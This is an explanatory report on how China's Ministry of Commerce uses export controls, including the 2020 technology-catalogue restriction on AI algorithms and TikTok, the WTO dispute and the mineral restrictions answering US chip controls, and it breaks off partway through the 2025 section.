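# China's Ministry of Commerce: export controls and responses to US chip restrictions

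## The ministry's legal powers and the 2020 control on AI algorithms

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) is responsible for the country's domestic and foreign trade. It negotiates trade agreements, investigates dumping and subsidies, and speaks for China when another country restricts trade with it. It also decides who may export dual-use items, which are goods, technologies and services with both civilian and military uses. For years this power drew little attention outside the export business, but it became one of China's main ways of responding to the United States after 2022, when Washington began cutting Chinese buyers off from advanced AI chips.

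The ministry's Bureau of Industry Security and Import-Export Control handles export controls and drafts the licensing rules, as a consultation notice republished by the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department (2025) shows. The bureau also has a shorter name, the Bureau of Security and Control. Both names appear at the top of Sinocism's *MOFCOM Announcement No. 26 of 2026* (2026), a translation of a notice about reporting mineral smuggling.

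### Where the ministry's authority stops

A State Council regulation on dual-use items, in force since 1 December 2024, limits what MOFCOM can decide alone. *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the text in English. Major export control policies need approval from the State Council, China's cabinet, and in some cases also from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. MOFCOM needs the same approval before it can ban the export of an item, ban its export to a particular country, or impose a temporary control on something not yet on the list. An export ban announced by MOFCOM is therefore a decision of the central government rather than of the ministry alone.

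Customs officers stop the goods at the border and ask MOFCOM when they cannot tell whether a shipment needs a licence. According to China Daily's *China's Export Controls* (2021), MOFCOM regulates nuclear dual-use items jointly with the China Atomic Energy Authority, and biological ones with the agriculture ministry and the National Health Commission. Separate authorities license arms exports.

The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, houses the office that screens foreign investment for security risks, a power used in the 2026 review of Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus. The commission also works with MOFCOM to assess foreign sanctions.

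### The Export Control Law

The legal basis for dual-use licensing is the Export Control Law, in force since 1 December 2020. In a 2026 report from China Kennisnetwerk, a Dutch research network, Dechun Zhang and Ruoxin Su argue that from the late 1990s China controlled exports mainly to keep up with the global trend towards non-proliferation. They say the 2020 law made it easier for policymakers to use the same controls for economic statecraft.

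The text of the Export Control Law gives a fair amount of support to the view that it is meant for more than non-proliferation. Article 48, in the official translation carried by China Justice Observer's *Export Control Law of China (2020)*, lets China take countermeasures against any country that endangers its national security or interests "by abusing export control measures". A law concerned only with non-proliferation would not need this retaliation clause. "National interest" also appears throughout as a ground for control, without a definition. The State Council Information Office's white paper *中国的出口管制* ("China's Export Controls", 2021) sets out the government's doctrine that China follows a holistic view of national security, meets its international obligations, promotes cooperation and firmly opposes the abuse of export controls.

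### How a licence works

An exporter first has to work out whether its product is on MOFCOM's list of dual-use items, and can ask the ministry if it cannot tell. MOFCOM merged its older dual-use lists into this one in late 2024, and China Briefing's *China Issues New Export Control Regulations* (2024) put the total at about 700 items.

An item that is not on the list may still need a licence. MOFCOM can place it under temporary control for up to two years and extend that twice, after which it must drop the control or move the item to the permanent list. Under a catch-all provision, an exporter must also apply for a licence for any product if it knows, ought to know, or has been told by the authorities that the export may endanger national security or interests, contribute to weapons of mass destruction, or be used for terrorism.

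The Chinese exporter applies, not the foreign buyer. It submits the contract, a technical description or test report, and documents certifying who will use the item and for what. MOFCOM may ask for the buyer's own government to issue or certify those documents. The exporter can seek one of two kinds of licence:

- A single-item licence covers one export of a specific item to one end user, and lasts up to a year.
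- A general licence covers repeated exports to one or more end users, and lasts up to three years.

Exporters need only register the shipment and obtain a certificate in a few routine cases, such as returning repaired goods to a customer or sending spare parts for civilian aircraft. MOFCOM's 2021 guidance encouraged exporters of dual-use items to set up internal compliance systems, and the 2024 regulation allows only exporters with a working system to apply for a general licence.

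MOFCOM then has 45 working days to decide. It weighs national security and interests, the sensitivity of the item, the destination, the end user and the exporter's record, among other things. Time that the ministry spends consulting experts or inspecting the exporter or end user does not count towards the 45 days, and there is no deadline for exports important enough to need State Council approval. The government could therefore easily slow shipments under these rules without refusing any of them.

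The controls continue after a licence is approved. Customs will not release the goods without the licence. The exporter must report on shipping, arrival, installation and use. The end user must promise not to change the use of the item or pass it to anyone else without MOFCOM's permission, and the ministry may check. If the exporter learns that the end user or the use has changed, it must stop exporting and report the change. Under the same regulation, a Chinese company that receives a request from a foreign government for an on-site export control check must tell MOFCOM at once and may not agree to the visit without the ministry's consent.

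Fines rise with the value of the deal. A company that ships a million yuan's worth of controlled goods without a licence (about $147,000 at the rate CSET uses) loses its illegal gains and pays a fine of five to ten million yuan. If the buyer is on MOFCOM's export control list, the fine doubles to between ten and twenty million. Freight companies, banks and online platforms that knowingly help an illegal export face fines of three to five times the turnover. MOFCOM can also refuse to accept the exporter's licence applications for five years and bar the responsible managers from the trade for the same period. Serious cases are crimes, and managers convicted in court can be barred for life.

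Since 15 September 2026, State Council Order No. 841 has allowed the authorities to stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export control rules and may endanger industrial or technological security. The lawyers Song and Guan stress that a person's employer or occupation is not sufficient grounds, and that the authorities must give written reasons. However, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city agency 深圳市商务发展促进中心, points out that the order sets no maximum length for this kind of exit ban, although it limits others to three years.

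### Reach beyond China's borders

Article 44 of the law makes organisations and individuals outside China liable for breaches that endanger its security or obstruct its international obligations, but leaves open what a foreign company would have to do to commit one. Article 49 of the 2024 regulation is more concrete. MOFCOM may require foreign companies to follow the Chinese rules when they transfer any of these to specific countries or buyers:

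- specific dual-use items that originated in China
- foreign-made dual-use items that contain specific Chinese dual-use items
- foreign-made dual-use items produced with specific Chinese technology or other Chinese dual-use items

Covington's *China Promulgates New Dual-Use Export Control Regulations* (2024) compares Article 49 to two US rules. The de minimis rule brings a foreign-made product under US control once its share of controlled American content reaches a set threshold. The foreign direct product rule covers goods that foreign factories make with American technology, and the United States has relied on it heavily to keep advanced chips from China. Unlike the de minimis rule, Article 49 sets no threshold. It authorises MOFCOM to impose controls, which the ministry has to specify item by item, as it did for rare earths in October 2025.

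### Three lists of foreign organisations

MOFCOM keeps three lists of foreign companies and institutions, which are easy to confuse.

The watch list is the mildest measure. MOFCOM can put a foreign importer or end user on it if the ministry cannot verify where goods went because the company failed to cooperate with a check or supply documents in time. Exports to a listed company remain legal, but the seller cannot use a general licence and must file a risk assessment, and the ministry's 45-day deadline for reviewing the licence application no longer applies. A company gets off the list if it cooperates and the check finds nothing wrong.

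MOFCOM can put importers and end users on its export control list if they have broken their end-use promises, may endanger China's national security or interests, or would use dual-use items for terrorism. It can then prohibit or restrict their purchases of these items and halt shipments already under way. An exporter with a special need to deal with one of them can apply for permission. "May endanger national interests" is a very low bar, and a company can meet it without ever having misused a Chinese product. The ministry uses the control list alongside a watch list. In mid-2026 it placed 20 Japanese entities on the control list and another 20 on the watch list, according to the 6 July bulletin of the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Center (深圳市商务发展促进中心).

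The Unreliable Entity List has a different legal basis and much broader effects. MOFCOM issued the rules for it in September 2020. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) describes the list's targets as foreign entities that cut off supplies to Chinese companies or discriminate against them without commercial justification, or that harm China's national interests. A foreign supplier that drops a Chinese customer under American pressure fits the first half of that description. The penalties extend beyond dual-use items and can include a ban on all trade with China, a ban on investing there, and refusal of entry to the company's staff.

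MOFCOM then left the list empty for more than two years. It made the first listings in February 2023, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026). The ministry added two American arms makers, Lockheed Martin and a unit of Raytheon, over their sales to Taiwan. Neither had much business in China to lose, so the listings were mostly symbolic.

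Listing is also easy to reverse or put on hold. On 4 April 2025, MOFCOM listed 11 US entities, barring them from trade with China and from new investment there. It later suspended the measures, and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports that it extended the suspension by two months in November 2026. Chinese companies that want to deal with the 11 may still have to apply first. Such a suspension has little downside for China, which can still reinstate the measures.

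### The blocking rules

While the lists punish foreign companies directly, the blocking rules, which MOFCOM issued on 9 January 2021, are meant to make it risky for others to comply with American sanctions. Banks, insurers and shipping companies often comply even when they have no legal duty to, because they fear being sanctioned themselves.

Geopolitechs' *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions* (2026) explains the procedure. If a foreign measure prevents a Chinese company from doing normal business with a third country, the company must report this to MOFCOM within 30 days. A group of government departments led by MOFCOM then assesses whether the measure is an "unjustified extra-territorial application" of foreign law. If it is, MOFCOM can issue an order prohibiting anyone from recognising, enforcing or observing the measure. Chinese companies facing conflicting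 demands from the two governments can ask for an exemption from the order, and MOFCOM should normally answer within 30 days. Anyone who suffers a loss because another party obeyed the foreign measure can sue that party in a Chinese court.

MOFCOM issued no such order for five years, until 2 May 2026, when it issued one against US sanctions on five Chinese oil refiners that Washington accused of buying Iranian oil. The order applies to Chinese citizens and companies, the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, and foreign nationals in China, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). An American bank's Shanghai branch now breaks Chinese law if it refuses to handle a payment for one of the refiners, but faces penalties in the US if it agrees.

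It is unclear how much the order will hurt anyone. The rules provide for fines but, according to Morrison Foerster, don't specify amounts. Lawsuits may be a bigger risk than fines. In February and March 2026, before the order was issued, Haiyue, a Chinese state-controlled energy company, sued the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks for about $40 million over a payment that failed because of US sanctions. It relied on principles from the blocking rules and from China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Courts in Beijing and Shanghai accepted the cases but had not decided them when Morrison Foerster wrote.

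The May order appears to be the only one issued under the 2021 rules so far. When the United States sanctioned two Chinese companies in November 2026 for reasons connected with Cuba, MOFCOM protested and reserved the right to take "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese firms* (2026). Later orders against European Union subsidy investigations rest on Decree 835, a State Council regulation of April 2026 described in CMS's *State Council Decree 835 countering unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction measures in practice*. MOFCOM never used the blocking rules against American chip controls, even though those controls stop companies in Taiwan or the Netherlands from selling to Chinese customers, which looks like the kind of interference with third-country trade that the rules describe. One possible reason is that a Chinese order would have little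 influence on a supplier whose factories are abroad and full of American equipment.

### The technology catalogue and the August 2020 revision

China first controlled AI algorithms in 2020 through its catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export, which is older than these laws and falls under separate regulations on technology trade. MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology first issued the catalogue in 2001 and had revised it only once before 2020, in 2008. Much of it has little to do with security in the usual sense. Steptoe's *China Updates Its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export* mentions methods for making certain teas and for raising pandas.

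On 28 August 2020 the two ministries published a revision of the technology export catalogue. Ren, Huo and colleagues (2020), in *China Amended its Technology Export Catalogue*, counted 53 changes. The ministries deleted four prohibited entries and five restricted ones, added 23 restricted entries, and revised 21 others. The new restricted entries include drones, lasers, 3D printing and the breeding of cashmere goats.

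The AI technologies are not among those 23, although people often describe them that way. The ministries added them as five extra points under an existing entry for information processing technology, which CSET's *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog* (2020) translates:

- speech synthesis
- AI interactive interfaces, including speech recognition and voice wake-up
- speech evaluation, such as automatic scoring of reading aloud
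- intelligent grading of exam papers
- personalised recommendation based on data analysis

The first four come with examples in brackets. Personalised recommendation has none, so the phrase could cover almost any system that uses data about users to pick content for them, from a video app's feed to a shoe shop's "you may also like" panel. Steptoe similarly argued that the revised catalogue's generic wording leaves the government a good deal of discretion.

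All five are restricted technologies, which can be exported with the government's permission, unlike prohibited technologies, which cannot be exported at all. The exporter has to obtain permission in two stages. It first applies to the commerce department of its province or city, which has 30 working days to decide whether to issue a letter of intent. The exporter may begin substantive negotiations and sign a contract with a foreign party only after it receives that letter. It then applies for the export licence, which takes up to another 15 working days, and the contract takes effect only once the licence is granted. Exporting without a licence can lead to a fine of one to five times the illegal gains, or to prosecution.

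The Chinese government has a say before the parties can properly negotiate, whereas an American export licence usually comes into play once there is a deal to approve. Under the Chinese rules, "export" covers any transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment or cooperation, including a transfer from a parent company to its foreign subsidiary.

### TikTok

The revision came while ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, was in talks with several US companies to sell the app's American operations, which the US government had ordered it to divest. The most valuable part of TikTok was arguably its recommendation algorithm, the software that selects the next video for each user.

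The day after the catalogue came out, the state news agency Xinhua quoted Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing. Cui said that two of the new points, AI interactive interfaces and personalised recommendation, might involve ByteDance's technology, and advised the company to consider whether to suspend substantive negotiations. CSET's translator thought the leadership had used a professor rather than an official to signal its view while keeping its options open. According to press reports cited by Steptoe, Chinese officials also told ByteDance that it would have to submit any deal for approval.

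When a reporter asked on 3 September whether the revision was meant to delay the sale, MOFCOM spokesman Gao Feng said the list did not target any specific firm, according to CGTN's *China* (2020), a report from the state broadcaster. His answer is somewhat plausible, because the catalogue was twelve years old and the revision also covered unrelated technologies such as vitamin fermentation and wind tunnels. But the timing seems unlikely to be a coincidence, and a general revision would have been a convenient place for a rule aimed at one company. Gao's answer also did not settle whether the control covered the sale, since a rule can apply to a company without naming it.

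Only the transfer of the technology needed a Chinese licence, so ByteDance could presumably have sold TikTok's American business, with its brand and users, without one if it kept the algorithm in China. ByteDance applied to the Beijing city commerce bureau for a licence in September 2020, but the sale stalled. American courts blocked the Trump administration's attempt to ban the app, and the Biden administration dropped the ban in 2021. In March 2023, when the US government was again pressing for a sale, MOFCOM's spokeswoman said more bluntly that selling TikTok would involve exporting technology and would have to go through China's licensing procedures.

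The deal that finally closed, in January 2026, followed a 2024 US law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or see it banned. A new joint venture took charge of American users' data, content moderation and the security of the algorithm. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX hold 15% each, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. ByteDance licensed the algorithm to the venture instead of selling it, and the venture retrains it on American users' data in Oracle's cloud. Under China's wide definition, such a licence is still an export of technology, so the arrangement needed Chinese consent, much as an outright sale would have. It is harder to judge how far the catalogue explains the outcome, because ByteDance had its own reasons not to hand its best software to a competitor.

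## 2022 to 2024: answers to US chip controls and the first mineral controls

The United States restricted chip sales to China in three main rounds. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, limited China's access to advanced computing chips, supercomputer parts and the equipment for making advanced chips. In its announcement, which the trade site EMSNow reposted, BIS said it acted because China used such items in advanced weapons.

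Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, then made slightly weaker versions of its chips for Chinese customers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), it cut the speed of the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, which put them just under the limit. BIS ended this workaround on 17 October 2023 by dropping link speed as a criterion and adding a limit on "performance density", roughly how much computing a chip does for its size, according to its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). It also extended the controls to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

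The third round came on 2 December 2024. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) covers 24 more types of chip-making equipment, three types of software, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. BIS also added 140 organisations to the US Entity List, which bars them from receiving controlled American items without a licence.

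MOFCOM protested the first round of US chip controls and filed a lawsuit over them. One day after the third round, it imposed its own export ban.

### The WTO complaint

China complained about the October 2022 controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO) within two weeks, according to Kanth (2022) in *WTO*. On 12 December it opened a formal WTO dispute, DS615, by requesting consultations with the United States. Wang reported in *China files WTO suit against US over chip export controls* that MOFCOM called the US controls "a typical practice of trade protectionism".

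In its request for WTO consultations, published in Spanish as *Solicitud de celebración de consultas presentada por China* (2022), China argues that export controls should serve non-proliferation, and that the United States controls about 1,000 items beyond the roughly 1,800 covered by international arrangements. The best evidence it cites is a US statute that makes leadership in science and technology a goal of export control policy, and a September 2022 speech in which Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips.

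Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, goes through the legal claims. The main ones are:

- Exports to China face requirements that exports of the same goods to other WTO members do not. China says this breaks the most-favoured-nation rule in Article I of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT).
- The licence requirements restrict exports in a way that Article XI of the GATT prohibits.
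- The US government told certain chip companies to apply for licences before it had published the new rules.
- The controls prevent patent owners from selling or licensing their patents, contrary to the WTO's intellectual property agreement.

The United States agreed to talk but denied that the WTO had any authority over the matter. A US trade spokesman said the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for national security, according to RTHK's *China starts WTO action against US chip curbs* (2022). The US ambassador to the WTO took the same position in a letter (Pagán, 2023) that let Taiwan join the consultations as a major chip supplier. The United States argues that the security exceptions in the treaties, above all Article XXI of the GATT, let each country decide for itself what its essential security requires.

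WTO panels have not accepted that view. Days before China filed, a panel ruled against the Trump administration's 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs. The panel found that the United States had not imposed them in a "time of war or other emergency in international relations", one of the conditions in Article XXI (Kanth, 2022, *Trade*). The US government rejected the ruling and kept the tariffs.

Chips are probably a harder case for China than steel was, because Article XXI also covers trade in goods that supply a military. There is hardly any precedent. In 1949 Czechoslovakia challenged American export licensing that treated Eastern Europe worse than other destinations. The other members sided with the United States on security grounds and never decided whether the unequal treatment broke Article I. Jaffe considers the legality of the chip controls "a surprisingly close call".

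China's WTO complaint about the US chip controls may never get a ruling. China has amended it three times, most recently in January 2025, but no panel has heard the case. WTO rules let a complainant ask for a panel 60 days after requesting consultations, so China could have asked for one as early as February 2023.

One reason for holding back is that winning would achieve little. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which now has no judges, so a losing country can leave a case unresolved by appealing. The United States did this after China won a separate dispute over American tax credits, according to Third World Network.

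A second possible reason is that China now restricts its own exports on national security grounds, and a ruling that narrowed the exception would apply to China too. In 2014 the WTO ruled against China's export quotas on rare earths, and China abolished them. *Litigating Rivalry* (Comerma, 2026) describes litigation among the great powers as "partly legal enforcement, partly bargaining leverage". DS615 has led to no enforcement and apparently little leverage.

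### The ministry's standard argument

MOFCOM has made nearly the same argument after every round of US controls. It says that the United States "overstretches" the concept of national security, abuses export controls and bullies other countries into following. It adds that the chip industry is highly globalised, so the controls disrupt supply chains and hurt American companies as well as Chinese ones. Its statements usually end by promising "necessary measures". CGTN's *China strongly opposes U.S. inclusion of Chinese firms on entity list* (2023) reports the October 2023 version, and Beijing Review has a longer one from 2 December 2024, in which the ministry also accused Washington of "economic coercion". MOFCOM was still using much of the same language in October 2025.

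The United States replies that the controls are narrow and concern military use. BIS calls its approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a small number of technologies. Its officials point to China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which the armed forces draw on commercial technology. They argue that advanced AI could speed up military decisions, help develop weapons and support surveillance. The 2023 rule also exempted chips for consumer applications, which is consistent with the claim that the controls are narrow.

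By December 2024, the US controls had expanded to cover memory, software and foreign-made equipment containing any amount of American chips. BIS said that round was meant to slow the country's development of AI that could change warfare and to impair China's "indigenous semiconductor ecosystem". Such an industry makes chips for cars and phones as well as for missiles, so MOFCOM's complaint that the United States wants to hold back Chinese industry is partly right by Washington's own account. This doesn't make the military concern a pretext, because the same chips can be used to train a shopping assistant or a targeting system, and controls meant to block military use also restrict commercial use.

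MOFCOM's complaint about "long-arm jurisdiction", which Global Times reported in December 2024, is harder to defend, because the day after MOFCOM objected to American rules on trade between China and third countries, it issued its own rule on trade between third countries and the United States.

### Other disputes and the information exchange

The ministry protested against a string of other US and allied measures in these years, mostly without acting on them.

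China called the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, discriminatory. It raised the subsidies in WTO committees and in May 2023 asked the WTO to supervise them, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Criticizes US Semiconductor Law as "Supply Chain Disruption"*. When BIS added the Chinese AI chip designers Biren and Moore Threads and their subsidiaries to the Entity List in October 2023, MOFCOM issued its usual statement.

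Japan and the Netherlands, which produce much of the world's chip-making equipment, agreed in early 2023 to restrict sales to China. China demanded that they and the United States notify the WTO of the agreement, Space Daily reported in *China calls for WTO review of US-led chip export restrictions*. In August 2023 President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese chips and AI, and MOFCOM said it was seriously concerned and reserved the right to respond.

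In December 2024 the US Trade Representative opened an investigation under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices, into China's older-generation chips. MOFCOM replied, citing US Commerce Department data, that Chinese chips had only 1.3% of the American market. The investigation ended with a new tariff set at 0% until June 2027, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Issues Affirmative Determination in China Semiconductor Section 301 Investigation* (2026).

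The two governments made one attempt at cooperation in August 2023, when commerce ministers Gina Raimondo and Wang Wentao set up an export control information exchange. Officials held the first meeting in Beijing the next day. Raimondo said the exchange was meant to reduce misunderstandings about how the United States enforced its rules, and she ruled out negotiating the rules themselves. Seven weeks later BIS issued the October 2023 controls.

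### Gallium and germanium

MOFCOM took its first real countermeasure on 3 July 2023, when it and the customs administration announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. Deloitte's *China imposes export controls on gallium and germanium related Items* (2023) lists 14 controlled items, eight of gallium and six of germanium.

Gallium and germanium are minor metals that are hard to replace in the products that use them. Manufacturers combine gallium with arsenic or nitrogen to make chips that handle high frequencies and high power better than silicon does, for radar, phones, chargers and LEDs. Germanium is transparent to infrared light, so it goes into the lenses of thermal cameras and night-vision equipment. It also goes into optical fibre and satellite solar cells. AI processors consist mainly of silicon, so the controls would not stop Nvidia from making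 them. They were a bigger problem for defence contractors and makers of optical equipment.

China produced about 98% of the world's raw gallium and about 60% of its refined germanium, more because of its industry than its geology. According to LexBlog, refiners get both metals as by-products of processing other ores, mainly aluminium and zinc ores. China has an enormous aluminium industry and low costs. Other countries could produce gallium, and several used to, but companies don't expand aluminium refineries just to get a few more tonnes of it.

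MOFCOM said the controls did not target any country. Winston & Strawn wrote in *China Places Export Controls on Raw Materials Used in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023) that they appeared "calculated to respond" to the chip controls of the United States and its allies. The timing supports the firm's reading, since the Dutch government had published its equipment controls three days earlier.

Foreign buyers rushed to stock up before the deadline. China exported 7.58 tonnes of gallium products in July, up 373% on June, Global Times reported from customs data. In August it exported no gallium or germanium. This was consistent with normal processing, since MOFCOM had up to 45 working days to review an application and an exporter who applied on 1 August could have waited until October. The ministry said in September that it had approved some applications, and shipments resumed at a lower level.

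Chinese customs data reported by Reuters show no shipments of gallium or germanium metal to the United States in the first ten months of 2024, although the country had been among the five largest markets for both a year earlier. The licensing system apparently had nearly the same effect as an embargo even before China announced one.

Outside China, the prices of gallium and germanium roughly doubled between mid-2023 and the end of 2024. For gallium, the increase was a small burden. American companies use about 20 tonnes a year, which would cost around $12 million at the late 2024 price of roughly $600 a kilogram. A shortage would do more harm than higher prices. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on both metals could reduce US economic output by $3.4 billion, mostly through lost production in industries that need them. That is about 0.01 per cent of the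 American economy, but the loss would fall on a few companies, some of them military suppliers.

If MOFCOM meant the licensing requirements to deter further US chip controls, they failed. BIS tightened its controls in October 2023, less than three months after the requirements took effect, and again in December 2024.

### Graphite, rare earth technology and antimony

The ministry continued to add materials to its export controls. On 20 October 2023, three days after the second round of US chip controls, it announced new licence requirements for high-grade graphite, the main material in the negative electrode of electric car batteries.

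On 21 December 2023 MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology revised the technology catalogue, the list they had used in the TikTok dispute. They prohibited exports of technology for extracting and separating rare earths, for producing rare earth metals and alloys, and for making some kinds of rare earth magnet. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals with very similar chemistry, so separating them can take hundreds of successive steps, and Chinese companies have the most experience at it. The ban made it harder for other countries to build refineries with Chinese help, and so to become less dependent on China. It did not reduce anyone's supply of the metals.

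The two ministries had put a draft out for comment a year earlier, so this ban was not simply an answer to the October chip rule. The revision also shortened the catalogue overall, removing 34 entries and adding only four.

On 15 August 2024 the ministry announced export controls on antimony, with licences required from 15 September. Manufacturers use antimony in flame retardants, lead-acid batteries and ammunition, and China mined about half of the world's supply in 2023. The same announcement covered certain equipment and technology for superhard materials such as synthetic diamond, used for cutting and grinding. Chinese exports of antimony products fell by 97% between September and October, according to Reuters. Antimony prices in Europe more than tripled during 2024, to nearly $40,000 a tonne.

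### Announcement No. 46

By late November 2024, the press was reporting that Washington planned to restrict up to 200 more Chinese chip companies. MOFCOM spokesman He Yadong condemned the plan on 28 November (China Daily, 2024) and, according to the ministry's transcript, promised "necessary measures" if the United States went ahead. BIS published its rules on 2 December. MOFCOM issued Announcement No. 46 the next day, with immediate effect.

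MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), which CSET translated, has only two numbered clauses and a paragraph about third countries.

The first clause bars Chinese exporters from supplying anything on China's dual-use list, not just minerals, to the American military or for any military purpose. The announcement does not define a military user. Exporters have to judge whether an American company that sells mostly to airlines but also to the Air Force counts as one, and a cautious exporter would refuse the order.

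The second clause bars exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States "in principle", whoever the buyer is, which leaves MOFCOM free to make exceptions. For graphite, the clause only requires stricter checks on the end user and end use. A graphite ban would have hurt China's own exporters, since China earns far more from battery materials than from gallium.

The announcement's final paragraph makes anyone in any country who passes the restricted Chinese items on to an American buyer legally liable. According to Thomson Reuters' *China export ban of critical minerals to the US*, no earlier Chinese export rule had contained such a broad ban on re-export. The new regulation on dual-use items, which has provisions on foreign companies, had come into force two days earlier. However, the announcement gives no procedure for enforcing the re-export ban, and China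 has little power over a foreign trader with no business or staff there.

The announcement cites national security and non-proliferation and does not mention chips, but almost everyone took it as retaliation. *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, called it the first Chinese mineral restriction to single out the United States and the first direct response to technology controls. MOFCOM is very unlikely to have written it overnight, and the warning on 28 November suggests that the ministry had a draft ready.

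China suspended the second clause in November 2025 and has since extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, but the ban on military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

### Whether the metals still reached American buyers

Trade data suggest that a good deal of Chinese antimony reached the United States through other countries. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the United States had imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, about as much as in the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, and each has a single smelter. Over the same months, both became leading destinations for Chinese antimony, although neither had been in the top ten in 2023. These figures are difficult to explain without rerouting,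 but they don't show which companies were responsible or how much of the metal Chinese exporters knew would end up in the United States.

The evidence on germanium is weaker. The Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, found that US imports from China fell by about six tonnes while imports from Belgium rose by about the same amount. Some of that increase could be Chinese metal resold through Belgium. But Umicore, a large Belgian germanium refiner that recycles scrap, would naturally have sold more to American customers who had lost their Chinese suppliers.

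MOFCOM seems to have believed the leaks were real. In May 2025 it accused foreign organisations of working with people in China to smuggle out controlled minerals, and it joined the police and customs in a campaign to stop the smuggling. American buyers could still get the metals, but they paid much more for them and could not be sure of the next shipment.

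## 2025: rare earth controls, the Nexperia dispute and the truce

MOFCOM's earlier controls on gallium, germanium and antimony had mostly made those metals more expensive. In April 2025 the ministry began requiring licences to export rare earths, and within two months car factories in North America, Europe and Japan had stopped production because they lacked parts.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited sales of advanced AI chips to most of the world. MOFCOM objected, as it had before, that the US was overstretching the concept of national security, and the Trump administration dropped the rule in May. On 4 February, as a new 10% US tariff took effect, MOFCOM began requiring export licences for certain tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium products. These metals are used in cutting tools, ammunition, solar panels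 and screens.

### The April licences

On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on almost every country, MOFCOM and the customs administration required export licences for seven "medium and heavy" rare earths, with immediate effect. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) describes this as one of China's responses to the tariffs. But the requirement covered exports to every country, so it also affected European and Japanese companies.

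MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) covers the metals, their alloys, oxides and compounds, some magnets, and sputtering targets, the pieces of metal from which chipmakers deposit thin films. The seven elements have quite different uses:

- Dysprosium and terbium, in small amounts, keep neodymium magnets strong at high temperatures, for instance in an electric car's motor.
- Samarium and cobalt make a magnet that withstands even more heat. Missiles, aircraft and some chip-making machines contain them.
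- Yttrium protects turbine blades, and its compounds line the chambers of the machines that etch patterns into chips.
- Gadolinium goes into contrast agents for MRI scans, lutetium into PET scanners, and scandium into light aluminium alloys.

Neodymium is not on the list, so neodymium magnets, the most common kind of rare earth magnet, need a licence only if they contain dysprosium or terbium. Customs officers can't tell by looking whether a magnet contains either element, and under the announcement they hold a shipment while they question the exporter's declaration. In June the metals information service SMM reported in *Update on Export Control of Rare Earth Permanent Magnets and Magnetic Materials* (2025) that customs had confirmed the controls covered only three types of magnet: samarium-cobalt magnets, neodymium magnets containing dysprosium, and neodymium magnets containing terbium.

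The ministry had 45 working days to process an application, so an exporter who applied in the first week could have waited until June for a decision. China's magnet exports fell 45% year on year in April. In May they were 1.2 million kilograms, the lowest since early 2020, according to Euronews (2025). Some applicants had to choose between giving the Chinese authorities commercially sensitive information and going without magnets.

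In early June, CLEPA, the European car parts makers' association, said in *Urgent action needed as China's export restrictions on rare earths* that its industry had filed hundreds of applications since April and that about a quarter appeared to have succeeded. Several European plants and production lines had shut down. In Japan, Suzuki stopped making most versions of its Swift from 26 May to 6 June, Just Auto reported, citing the Nikkei newspaper.

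The best-known stoppage was at Ford's Chicago plant, which makes the Explorer. At the time, Ford said only that it had moved up a week of planned downtime, while a congressman blamed a shortage of minerals for the brakes, according to Argus' *Ford pauses production at Chicago plant*. Fortune (2025) reported that Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, confirmed in June that the company had been forced to shut factories and described its magnet supply as "hand-to-mouth".

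Motors, speakers, most sensors and magnetic phone cases generally need no export licence, even if they contain a controlled magnet, according to MOFCOM's answers to exporters. The Center for Information on Security Trade Controls (CISTEC), a Japanese export control body, quotes these answers in *中国によるレアアース関連貨物及び技術の輸出管理規制の強化について* (2025). A carmaker could therefore avoid the wait for a licence by buying whole motors from China instead of magnets, which would benefit Chinese motor makers.

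### Geneva, London and Brussels

The United States and China agreed in Geneva on 12 May to cut their tariffs for 90 days, and China promised to suspend or remove its non-tariff countermeasures. Companies expected to get licences faster, but Fortune found in June that they were still waiting.

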